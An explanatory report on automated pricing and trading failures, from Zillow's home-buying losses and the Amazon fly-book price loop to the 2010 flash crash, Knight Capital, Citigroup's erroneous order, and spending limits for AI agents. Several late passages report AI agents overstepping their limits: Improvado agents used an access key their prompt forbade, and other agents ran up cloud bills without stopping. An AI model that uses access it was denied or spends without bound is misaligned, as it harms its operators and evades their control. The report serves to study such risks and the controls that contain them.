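A better test would compare the houses whose owners refused the company's offer with the houses it bought. It would cover all the offers made in one city in one month and measure how far below the company's predicted price each house later sold. If the refused houses sold for 4% less than predicted and the purchased houses for 7% less, then about 4 points of the 7 came from the market forecast and 3 from adverse selection. The company would have to allow for repairs and for any rush to sell its own stock. Zillow knew its own resale prices and was already tracking the refused houses, so it had most of the data it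 needed.

Acceptance rates alone can't settle the question, partly because companies count offers differently. Opendoor made 2.1 million offers in 2021 and bought 1.8% of the houses, according to *Building a Better Mousetrap*, an analysis of Opendoor's and Zillow's figures. But only 5% of those offers went to "real sellers", and 35% of those sellers sold to Opendoor. Zillow's 10% acceptance rate may be based on another definition of a serious seller.

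Changes in one company's acceptance rate are more useful. According to the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, Parker told analysts that the share of owners who accepted Zillow's offers rose rapidly in the second quarter of 2021. Adverse selection alone would not cause such a rise, but higher offers to everyone would. In the worked example with a standard deviation of 5%, adding 5 points to every offer raises acceptance from 50% to 84% and the loss per house from 1% to 3.4%. The average error specific to each house, among accepted offers, falls from 4.0% to 1.4%, because most offers are now too high and informed owners' decisions depend less on the individual errors. Parker's statement therefore suggests that much of Zillow's later loss came from offers that were generally too high, whether because of its models or the alleged overlays.

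Adverse selection probably added to the loss. In the model of Buchak and colleagues, when houses sell in about 30 days without an iBuyer, its market share falls almost to zero, and about 80% of the houses it buys after a "good" signal turn out to have the defect. The American market had reached roughly that speed by June 2021, when the typical listing found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Zillow bought far more houses in this market, when an iBuyer should have bought fewer.

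Amit Seru, another of the researchers, also thought that Zillow had bought the wrong houses. He told Kiger (2021), in *Flip Flop*, that the company had started buying unusual homes, hoping its model could value them, and had bid more than the model predicted for standard ones. His account also suggests testing whether Zillow did worse on unusual houses than on standard ones. Adverse selection should have that effect, while a bad forecast for a city should hurt both about equally.

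### What a more capable bidder could learn

Seru's examples of what the algorithms missed were a house's architectural style, local noise and whether the neighbours look after their lawns. A bidder could learn much of this from photographs, planning records and old listings, all of which current AI models can read. Better use of this public data would reduce the error and allow the bidder to buy some of the houses that iBuyers avoided.

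Other facts are known only to the owner, such as a cellar that floods every few years or a neighbour who plays the drums at night. Even the most capable bidder can't find these facts if they aren't in its data.

A better model helps more when more of the error comes from public facts the model failed to use, rather than from facts only the owner knows. Suppose the standard deviation is 5%, combining independent errors of 4% from the unused public facts and 3% from the owner's private knowledge. (The squares of independent errors add, and 16 plus 9 is 25.) A bidder that used every public fact would reduce the standard deviation to 3%, and its 1% loss in the earlier example would become a gain of about 0.6%. If the owner's private knowledge accounted for the 4% instead, a bidder that used every public fact would still lose about 0.2%.

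The buyer in the earlier example made 0.2% when owners were as uncertain as its model, and lost 1% when they knew the true value. An owner who uses an AI agent to value the house and collect rival offers comes closer to knowing the true value, which pushes the buyer towards that loss. AI agents working for sellers could therefore worsen the buyer's adverse selection even while its own model improves, much as a stronger agent tends to beat a weaker one in bargaining.

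A buyer can also make the deal depend less on its estimate of a home's value. In *iBuyer vs Agent*, Zhang, Lu and Gui analysed an iBuyer that relies on what owners report about their homes. In their theoretical model, an iBuyer without the market power to resell at competitive prices may fail to break even because of adverse selection. It can fix this by tying part of the payment to the resale price and adjusting the cash offer accordingly. Offering sellers a menu of contracts, a common answer to hidden information, can be expensive and may reduce the iBuyer's profits.

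An iBuyer might replace a $400,000 offer with $380,000 now and half of anything above $360,000 when the house is resold. An owner who expects the house to resell for $400,000 would still expect $400,000 in total. An owner who knows about $30,000 worth of hidden damp would expect it to resell for $370,000, and so would expect only $385,000 in total. This makes the offer less attractive to the sellers the company wants to avoid. But owners would have to wait for part of the money and bear some of the risk that prices will fall, and many people sell to an iBuyer to avoid both.

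## Price loops between automated sellers and traders

When two pricing programs form a feedback loop, both may lack any information about what the item is worth, whereas the homeowners who sold to Zillow knew something about their houses. The price can then leave any sensible range even though both programs are following their owners' instructions exactly.

### The $23.7 million book about flies

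In the spring of 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen checked the page repeatedly over the following days and reported his findings in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011).

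Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Prices rose almost 27% a round, doubling about every three days. The recorded prices fit the formula closely. Eisen saw bordeebook's copy listed at $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds of increases give $23.7 million, which matches the copy's peak price on 18 April.

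Eisen did not see where the climb began. Starting from $100, it would have gone like this:

| Rounds completed | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $11,600 |
| 30 | $125,000 |
| 40 | $1.35 million |
| 52 | $23.4 million |

So it takes about 52 rounds, or a little over seven weeks at one round a day. For the first week the book would have looked like an ordinary expensive textbook.

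Each rule made sense by itself. A seller that has a copy and wants to be the cheapest only needs to undercut its rival by a fraction of a percent, as profnath did. Bordeebook's reason for charging more is less obvious. It had far more customer ratings, so it may have expected some buyers to pay extra for a seller they trusted. Eisen's preferred guess was that bordeebook did not have the book. If a customer ordered it, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and forward it, so its price had to cover profnath's price and leave a profit. With profnath at $100, bordeebook would charge $127 and keep $27, less postage.

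Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) discusses an odd Amazon price. A reader suggested that two sellers might each list a book they don't own, planning to buy it from the other and charge 10% more. Their prices would rise 21% each time both sellers updated them, even if no copy of the book existed.

### When a loop runs away

Suppose one seller charges *a* times its rival's price and the rival charges *b* times the first seller's. After *n* rounds:

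price = starting price × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ

When two sellers take turns setting their prices at fixed multiples, *a* and *b*, of each other's price, the direction of prices depends on *a* × *b*. If the product is above 1, prices grow without limit. If it is below 1, they fall until they hit a floor, such as a seller's minimum price, or zero if there isn't one. They stay constant only if it is exactly 1. Two shops that each undercut the other by 1% have a product of 0.9801, so their prices halve in about 35 rounds.

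Whether prices climb depends only on the product of the two sellers' price multipliers, so one cautious seller can't necessarily hold back a loop. Although profnath always charged less than bordeebook, its discount was only 0.17%, while bordeebook's markup over profnath's price was 27%. To stop the climb, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21%.

A pricing rule is much safer when it gives some weight to information from outside the loop. Suppose bordeebook had thought the book was worth $50, and had charged the average of $50 and its usual 1.270589 times profnath's price. A $1 rise in profnath's price would then have raised bordeebook's by only about 64 cents, and the effect would have shrunk with every round. Both prices would have settled at about $68, wherever they started.

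The actual loop ended because somebody noticed the problem, and The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) credits profnath. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. The price had been corrected, but bordeebook was plainly still using the same rule, since its new price was 1.27059 times profnath's. If profnath had also gone back to its old rule, the book would have passed $23 million again in about 51 days.

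### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Nobody is known to have bought the fly book for millions. A loop between trading programs is more serious, because each step is a completed sale.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5% to 6% in four and a half minutes, which left them 9% to 10% below that morning's opening. They then recovered most of the loss in about a quarter of an hour. No news explained either movement. The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading.

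At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a large investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale had been running.

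This rule, like the booksellers', made sense. A large seller wants to avoid pushing the price down, and heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. Selling a small, constant share of the volume should make the seller hard to notice.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. With few other buyers left, their programs mostly sold to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

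The selling program counted all of this as volume, so it sold faster. The same company had sold 75,000 contracts once in the previous year, using human traders and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

The stability condition for the fly book applies here, with volume in place of price. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in total, because other programs resell it to one another. The program responds by selling another 0.09 × *m* contracts. If *m* is above about 11, each response is larger than the last and the selling accelerates without limit. If *m* is 5, the selling rate settles at about 1.8 times what it would have been if the program had ignored the trading it caused. So the loop could have made the sale much faster even if it was stable.

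### What the five-second pause did

At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade automatically paused the contract for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. The exchange had designed the pause to prevent one wave of forced sales from setting off the next. The contract had lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause. It hit its low for the day at the pause, began to rise almost immediately afterwards, and was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55.

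The pause probably worked by interrupting the rapid resale and giving buyers time to look at the price and return, which is roughly how the regulators' staff explained it. It can't have slowed the selling program much, because the program's selling rate depended on a full minute of trading volume and the pause lasted only five seconds. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterwards, finishing at about 2:51 while prices were climbing.

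The pause did not protect individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. It fell to one cent more than three minutes after the pause ended. US exchanges later also introduced pauses for individual shares.

### The dispute over the cause

The staff report did not name the selling company. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which said that it had not meant to disrupt the market and that as many as 250 other investors had been trading the contract. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day, and buyers were already scarce by mid-afternoon.

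Five years later, the US government named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in west London. London police arrested him in April 2015, and American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Spoofing exploits programs and people that use the list of waiting orders to judge where the price is going. A large block of sell orders suggests that many people want to sell, so other traders lower their prices. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the fake orders.

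The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes how Sarao kept his fake orders from being filled. One of his programs typically placed five large sell orders above the market price. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually within half a second, so that no buyer reached them. On 6 May he switched it on about 14 times, and while it ran, his orders made up more than 20% of all visible sell orders. He admitted gaining about $12.9 million from spoofing between 2009 and 2014. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to one count of spoofing, for orders from March 2014.

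Prosecutors said his actions contributed to the instability behind the crash (Fortune, 2016). In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after the government asked for leniency because he had helped it identify other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

It is doubtful that Sarao's orders helped cause the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined millisecond data on every E-mini order the exchange displayed and found that sell orders far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and found the regulators' account consistent with the data, but they could not rule out that some trading program had been watching those distant orders. Sarao's profits also suggest that his orders had small effects.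 The program made him at least $9.7 million over 3,653 uses, or about $2,600 per use, which he could earn on a large trade from a tiny price movement.

Aldrich and colleagues were less sure what ended the crash. Reports of trades in a popular fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. The five-second pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough on its own.

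Menkveld and Yueshen proposed another cause in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*. Normally, if a share or index is cheaper on one exchange than on another, traders buy it on the first and sell it on the second, which brings in buyers from the whole market. Menkveld and Yueshen found signs that this trade had broken down, leaving the large seller dependent on the buyers at one exchange. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges had drifted apart just before the crash, and the first shares to show such gaps were the first to crash. This account mostly adds to the regulators' by explaining why buyers were missing when the program sped up. It also fits the second half of the sale, when the program sold 40,000 contracts while the market was rising.

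### A day per round and seconds per round

Each round of the booksellers' loop took about a day, and the loop ran for weeks. Anyone at either company who looked at the listing could have stopped it, and the companies lost at most a few sales through the delay. During the flash crash, automated firms traded more than 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds. No one could have understood what was happening in that time, so only an automatic rule could interrupt the trading.

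The book's price was also only an asking price. Nobody buys at $23 million, and the seller can withdraw the offer without losing money. In the crash, investors sold at the low prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from their level just before the fall. They let trades closer to that level stand, so an investor who sold at 10% below the morning's price and bought back half an hour later lost the difference.

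### Agents that can recognise an absurd price

Bordeebook's formula had no check for whether a price was too high for a textbook, even at $23 million. A language model could have made that check and would probably have stopped raising the price before it got that high, but it might not have stopped the loop early. After five rounds the book would have cost about $330, which is believable for a rare scientific work, and each increase would have correctly followed the instruction to charge 27% more than profnath.

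In financial markets, recognising an absurd price may not help even late in the loop, because a trader can profit from an overpriced asset as long as others keep buying. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested this by repeating a 2008 experiment on people with 15 language models. Six forecasters predict the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays a dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its true value is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. The forecasts themselves determine the price:

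price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

This is a loop with a multiplier slightly below 1, so if all six forecasters repeat the last price, any excess over 60 shrinks by about 5% a period. A bubble forms only if they expect rises to continue, which pushes the multiplier above 1.

When all six forecasters were copies of one model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, defined as prices staying above 300 for at least three periods. Four of the five did so in every run. With three other models, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, prices stayed at or very near 60. The remaining seven produced no bubbles but made biased forecasts. Human groups had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

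The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of them had formed bubbles in single-model markets, yet about half of the 50 mixed runs produced a bubble, sometimes after 25 calm periods. The models that had identified the true value, 60, stopped forecasting it. Forecasters earned money only for predicting the next price to within 7, so a forecast of 60 earned nothing when the price was at 400.

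In markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always formed bubbles, the model that reasoned better about its rivals earned more and made prices less stable. Gemini 3 Flash started at 60, then began predicting the others' predictions. It earned 536 per period against their 388, and prices took 5.9 periods to halve after the peak, compared with 8.6 when all six models were Qwen. GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with the true value, which slowed the bubbles, and it earned only 320.

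Only one mixture of six models was tested, and Gemini 3 Flash identified the old experiment and sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in its instructions. An earlier experiment, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), had more reassuring results. Language models traded an asset with a known true value, both against copies of themselves and against other models, and did not reliably produce the large bubbles that people do. The results differ partly because the experiments used different models and markets, so the absence of large bubbles in one test is weak evidence about how the next generation of agents will behave.

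Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied a situation closer to the flash crash. They first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares, given various price changes, profits and losses. They then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made those decisions every four minutes, alongside traders who bought whenever the price fell below the true value. When the market had no agents, a sudden sale similar in size to the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2%.

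| 400 agents deciding like | Fall in price |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.3% |

DeepSeek tended to sell after a large fall if its shares had already lost money, so each agent's sale gave the others a reason to sell. Luna never traded on price changes alone and made the crash neither better nor worse. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the price fell 35.9%. An automatic freeze on orders after a sharp drop, combined with limits on each agent's holdings and losses, brought the fall back to 9.2%. Both controls worked without input from the model. The simulated market was thin, and the agents replayed recorded answers instead of reasoning again at each step, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen on a real exchange.

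Manipulators can use false news reports to mislead agents that read headlines, whereas Sarao had to fake orders. Wang and Saxena showed the three models the false message about explosions at the White House that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini sold in only 28% of its answers, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the message a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. With the original wording, it had apparently relied on its memory of the event instead of judging whether the report was plausible. Luna nearly always held its shares, usually with the explanation that the report needed confirmation.

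Neither 2026 experiment involved shops. A shop's customers can refuse an absurd price, so an agent pricing for a shop has less to gain than a trader from following a rival's price upwards. Agents that keep prices moderately high, but low enough that customers still pay, are a different problem that a check for absurd prices would not catch.

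## Spending limits and stops: Knight Capital, Citigroup and runaway agents

The May 2010 program sold futures contracts that its owner wanted to sell, but it sold them much too fast. On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, an American broker, made billions of dollars' worth of share trades that nobody had asked for. It ran for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

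The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a feature of Knight's order router that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier, in 2003, but left on its servers. The router, a program called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete, and did not retest it.

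In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new scheme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody checked it.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares it had already traded. The old code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order.

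Knight's staff could have caught the mistake before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the 9:30 opening, Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse, because orders reaching those servers then started Power Peg too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

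### A limit with no power to stop an order

The unwanted shares piled up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others, together more than 3,000 times the limit. The limit did not stop the orders because Knight had not connected it to the software that sent them. Staff were supposed to watch the account on a screen, but the screen did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior employees saw the account filling up when the market opened, but it held shares from several sources and they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

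A firm-wide capital limit tied to order entry would have stopped the trading at Knight. Before each order is sent, such a control adds the order's value to that of everything the firm has already bought, sold or ordered, and blocks the order if the total exceeds the limit. Assuming a steady pace, Knight's positions grew by about $148 million a minute. At that rate, a $500 million limit would have cut off the router in less than three and a half minutes. If losses grew in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $35 million.

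The $500 million limit would have had to apply to the total of Knight's purchases and short sales. The difference between them was only $350 million, so a limit on that figure would never have been reached.

A check that compared the orders leaving the router with the customer orders entering it could have caught the problem even sooner, as soon as the router sent orders for more shares than a customer had ordered. Knight's existing checks for mistaken orders mostly ran before orders reached the router, so they could not catch errors the router made. The firm also required order prices to be within 9.5% of the market price, but this limit did not cover these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

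US regulations already required the missing controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that appear to have the wrong price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

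Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could send mistaken orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million over the 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

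### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell $58 million worth of European shares. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the value in dollars. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the program prepared to sell $444 billion worth of shares in 349 orders.

The trader did check the total, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. But a data feed was down, and the program had substituted −1 for the missing index price, so the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, the expected figure for a sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

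A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the warnings that could be overridden, and chose to override them. One warning concerned the order's total value, which was far above a $100 million threshold, but it gave no figure because of the same missing data. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

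| What happened to the shares | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered them by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup actually sold them | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

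A warning works only if a person reads it, understands it and acts on it in time, while a block works without any of this. Citigroup's warnings did not stop any of the order, but its blocks, which the trader could not override, removed more than half of it within moments.

Citigroup's blocks still let through $196 billion, because they applied to each of the 349 orders separately. One block cancelled any order above $2 billion, so a basket of 349 orders could have reached $698 billion without triggering it. Citigroup's New York desk had also had a block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the whole sale.

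The damage was limited mainly because the trading algorithm was spreading the sale over the day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had received. The trader noticed at 9:07 that the desk's position was wrong and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% in the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Two other safeguards had weakened, largely unnoticed. One suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the accident. The other was human monitoring. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. During Citigroup's own sale, people on that desk were phoning colleagues and reading the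 news to find out why the market was falling.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Britain's banking supervisor, fined Citigroup another £33.9 million for failures that included Citigroup's controls on algorithmic trading, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

An AI agent could read all 711 warnings in seconds and would probably notice that 58 million index units are not worth $58 million, so better models should make this kind of mistake rarer. But an agent may also override a warning to finish its task, and it can do so as easily as the trader did.

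### Agents with nothing to stop their spending

The best-known case of runaway spending by an agent in 2026 comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the report, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the case in more detail.

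A global financial company, which the accounts do not name, used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record without stopping or asking for help, and each attempt used paid services. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls to those services and ran up a bill of about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions, because the company had let it write to the billing databases as well as read them.

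The calls cost about $3.30 on average, and the agent made at least four a second. No single call would have alarmed a person approving them one by one. Churchill's remedy is a limit that software checks before every paid call. Stopping the agent at the 200th call would have kept the bill under $700.

Another agent overspent by renting far too much computing power. In May 2026 its operator gave it full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyists' computer network. The agent rented five large servers and then repeatedly reran its setup instructions, which duplicated the equipment. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. AWS later agreed to reduce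 the bill to $1,894.

A budget alert would not have helped much, because AWS billing data can lag behind actual spending by up to 24 hours. An agent spending $50,000 an hour, like the one at the financial company, could spend $1.2 million in that time. AWS logs the creation of a new server within minutes, so an alert tied to that event comes much sooner than one tied to the bill. A rule that blocks the account from renting large servers prevents the purchase. InfoQ points out that these controls had existed for years.

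The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent probably would have picked a smaller server, but it would still have had permission to rent five big ones. If it had done so, the operator would still have learned about them from the card statement.

An agent needs a spending limit even if its prompt tells it not to spend. Agents at Improvado, a marketing-data company, ran into an obstacle, found a working access key on the machine and used it to spend $1,768 in one night, although their prompt had told them not to touch it. They could not have spent the money if the key had not been there.

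A real cap can also cover the wrong kind of spending. Kelly, writing for a company that sells controls for agents, notes that many tools limit what an agent spends on calls to a language model. Such a cap would not count the DN42 bill, which was for servers that the agent rented through tool calls.

We cannot tell from these cases how often agents overspend, because companies that sell controls publicise many of them and nobody reports the agents that stayed within budget. In one of the milder cases, a chief executive told Fortune (2026) that his agent had used about $1,000 in a weekend, which he called "pretty annoying". The amounts are much smaller than Knight's loss, largely because these agents could spend only on computing. An agent with access to a trading account could lose far more through the same kind of repetition.

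### What each kind of limit misses

A firm can limit prices, quantities, spending or the software's permission to act. Each limit leaves a gap that another has to cover.

| Limit | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Price floor and ceiling | A textbook at $23 million or a kettle at one cent | Wrong prices inside the range, any number of times |
| Rate of change | A sudden jump or fall | A slow drift; at 5% a day a price doubles in about two weeks |
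| Total exposure | A huge position built from small orders | A fall in the value of what the firm already holds |
| Spending cap | Payments beyond a fixed sum | Poor purchases under the cap, and costs charged elsewhere |
| Approval above a threshold | A large purchase that a person would refuse | Many small purchases, and large ones that a person approves without reading |
| Kill switch | Further action, once somebody uses it | Everything that happens before then |

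A ceiling on the price of a book would have ended the fly-book loop in its first weeks. A ceiling on house prices would have done little for Zillow, which expected to lose 5% to 7% on each house in late 2021, because no sensible ceiling is tight enough to catch an offer that is 6% too high. A limit on the total value of unsold houses would have worked better, since Zillow's losses grew with the number it bought. But managers with a purchase target, as Zillow's had, have a strong reason to raise any limit that keeps them from meeting it.

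An approval threshold has a similar weakness to Citigroup's block on single orders. If an agent needs approval only for purchases above $50, it can make 1,000 purchases of $49 and spend $49,000 without asking anyone. A daily cap of $500 limits this spending, though the agent can still waste $500 every day.

Limits are hard to set because a tight one blocks legitimate business, such as a large order or a necessary price rise when a supplier's costs jump. Each false alarm gives people a reason to loosen the limit, and in quiet times nobody has a reason to tighten it again. That is why Citigroup was still using its pandemic setting two years later. If that setting had had an expiry date, the limit would have returned to 5% automatically unless somebody renewed the exception.

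Firms also have to decide what happens after a stop. Knight still owned billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares when its router stopped, and its loss depended on the price at which it could sell them. When a shop switches off a faulty pricing program, the last wrong price may stay on the website, where customers can keep buying at it. The switch would need to restore an earlier price or take the product off sale.

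### The halts of 24 August 2015

A stop can do harm when other people need the price it interrupts. After the flash crash of 2010, US exchanges introduced limit up-limit down, a system that pauses trading in individual shares. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is 5% on either side for most of the day and wider around the opening. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes.

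US share prices dropped sharply at the opening on Monday 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Chinese shares. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities that day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments whose shares trade on an exchange. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 fell 26% below its previous close, while another that tracked the same index and owned essentially the same companies fell only about 8%.

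Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund costs $90 and its holdings are worth $100, they buy the fund and sell the holdings, which pushes the two prices together. That morning many shares had paused or not yet opened, so traders could not be sure what a fund's holdings were worth or trade them to protect themselves against a mistake. Many stopped bidding, and the funds fell further.

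The pauses then caused more pauses. A fund whose price fell below its band stopped trading, reopened with few buyers and got a new band around a price that was far too low. When buyers returned, the price could rise only to the top of that band before trading paused again. Some funds therefore paused repeatedly as their prices rose back towards the correct value.

The five-second pause of 2010 worked under easier conditions, because it stopped a single contract while traders could still see the prices of the underlying shares. In 2015 hundreds of pauses started and ended at different times, and each one removed a price that traders needed to value something else. The exchanges later changed the rules so that trading resumes only after an auction on the share's main exchange, which brings buyers and sellers together in one place.

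Companies that use AI agents could face a small version of this problem. Suppose a wholesaler's pricing agent stops after an error, and agents at 50 shops use its prices to set their own. The shops' agents need a rule for a missing price. If they keep using the last price, they may copy the error that caused the stop. If they all stop too, customers cannot buy from any of the shops.

### What a payment mandate limits

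The new payment protocols for consumers' agents include limits in the payment itself. These protocols are shared rules that let an agent, a shop and a bank exchange orders and payments. A mandate is a record of what the customer has authorised, signed with a cryptographic key so that the shop or bank can detect any later change.

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. Its original specification has three kinds of mandate. A customer who is present for the purchase signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and the total price. If the agent will buy later on its own, the customer signs an intent mandate in advance, which sets conditions for the purchase. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

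A cart mandate restricts the agent most, because the agent cannot change the item or the price after the customer signs. An intent mandate gives the agent more freedom. In Google's launch data format, it contained a description of the purchase in ordinary language, an expiry time and a setting that could require the customer to confirm the cart. It could also list permitted shops and products and require that the purchase be refundable. Google's announcement said customers could set price limits, but the launch format had no separate field for a maximum price, so a customer who wanted one would have put it in the description.

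A spending limit is stronger as a number than as a sentence. If the maximum is set at $120, a payment system can refuse a charge of $130. If the limit is worded as "running shoes for about $120, or a little more if they're really good", a program has to interpret it, and the signature proves only that the customer agreed to that wording.

OpenAI and Stripe released a different design, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in the same month. Under its payment specification, the shop receives a one-time credential that has a maximum amount and an expiry time and is restricted to a particular currency, shop and checkout. If an agent or shop tries to charge more or use the credential elsewhere, the attempt should be refused. This is a hard limit, much like the one-time card that Stripe's wallet issues to agents.

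Even a numerical maximum of $120 lets the agent pay $119 for shoes that another shop sells for $80. A shop that can read the mandate learns the most the customer will pay, so it has little reason to offer the shoes at $80. Sharing the maximum only with the payment company would protect the customer better, because the shop would learn only whether a given charge went through.

Limits on single purchases don't cap total spending either. An agent with 20 mandates of $120 each can spend $2,400, and neither protocol's launch design required a cap on the combined total. The wallet or the bank can impose one if all the purchases go through it. An agent with access to two wallets, each capped at $500 a month, can spend $1,000 a month.

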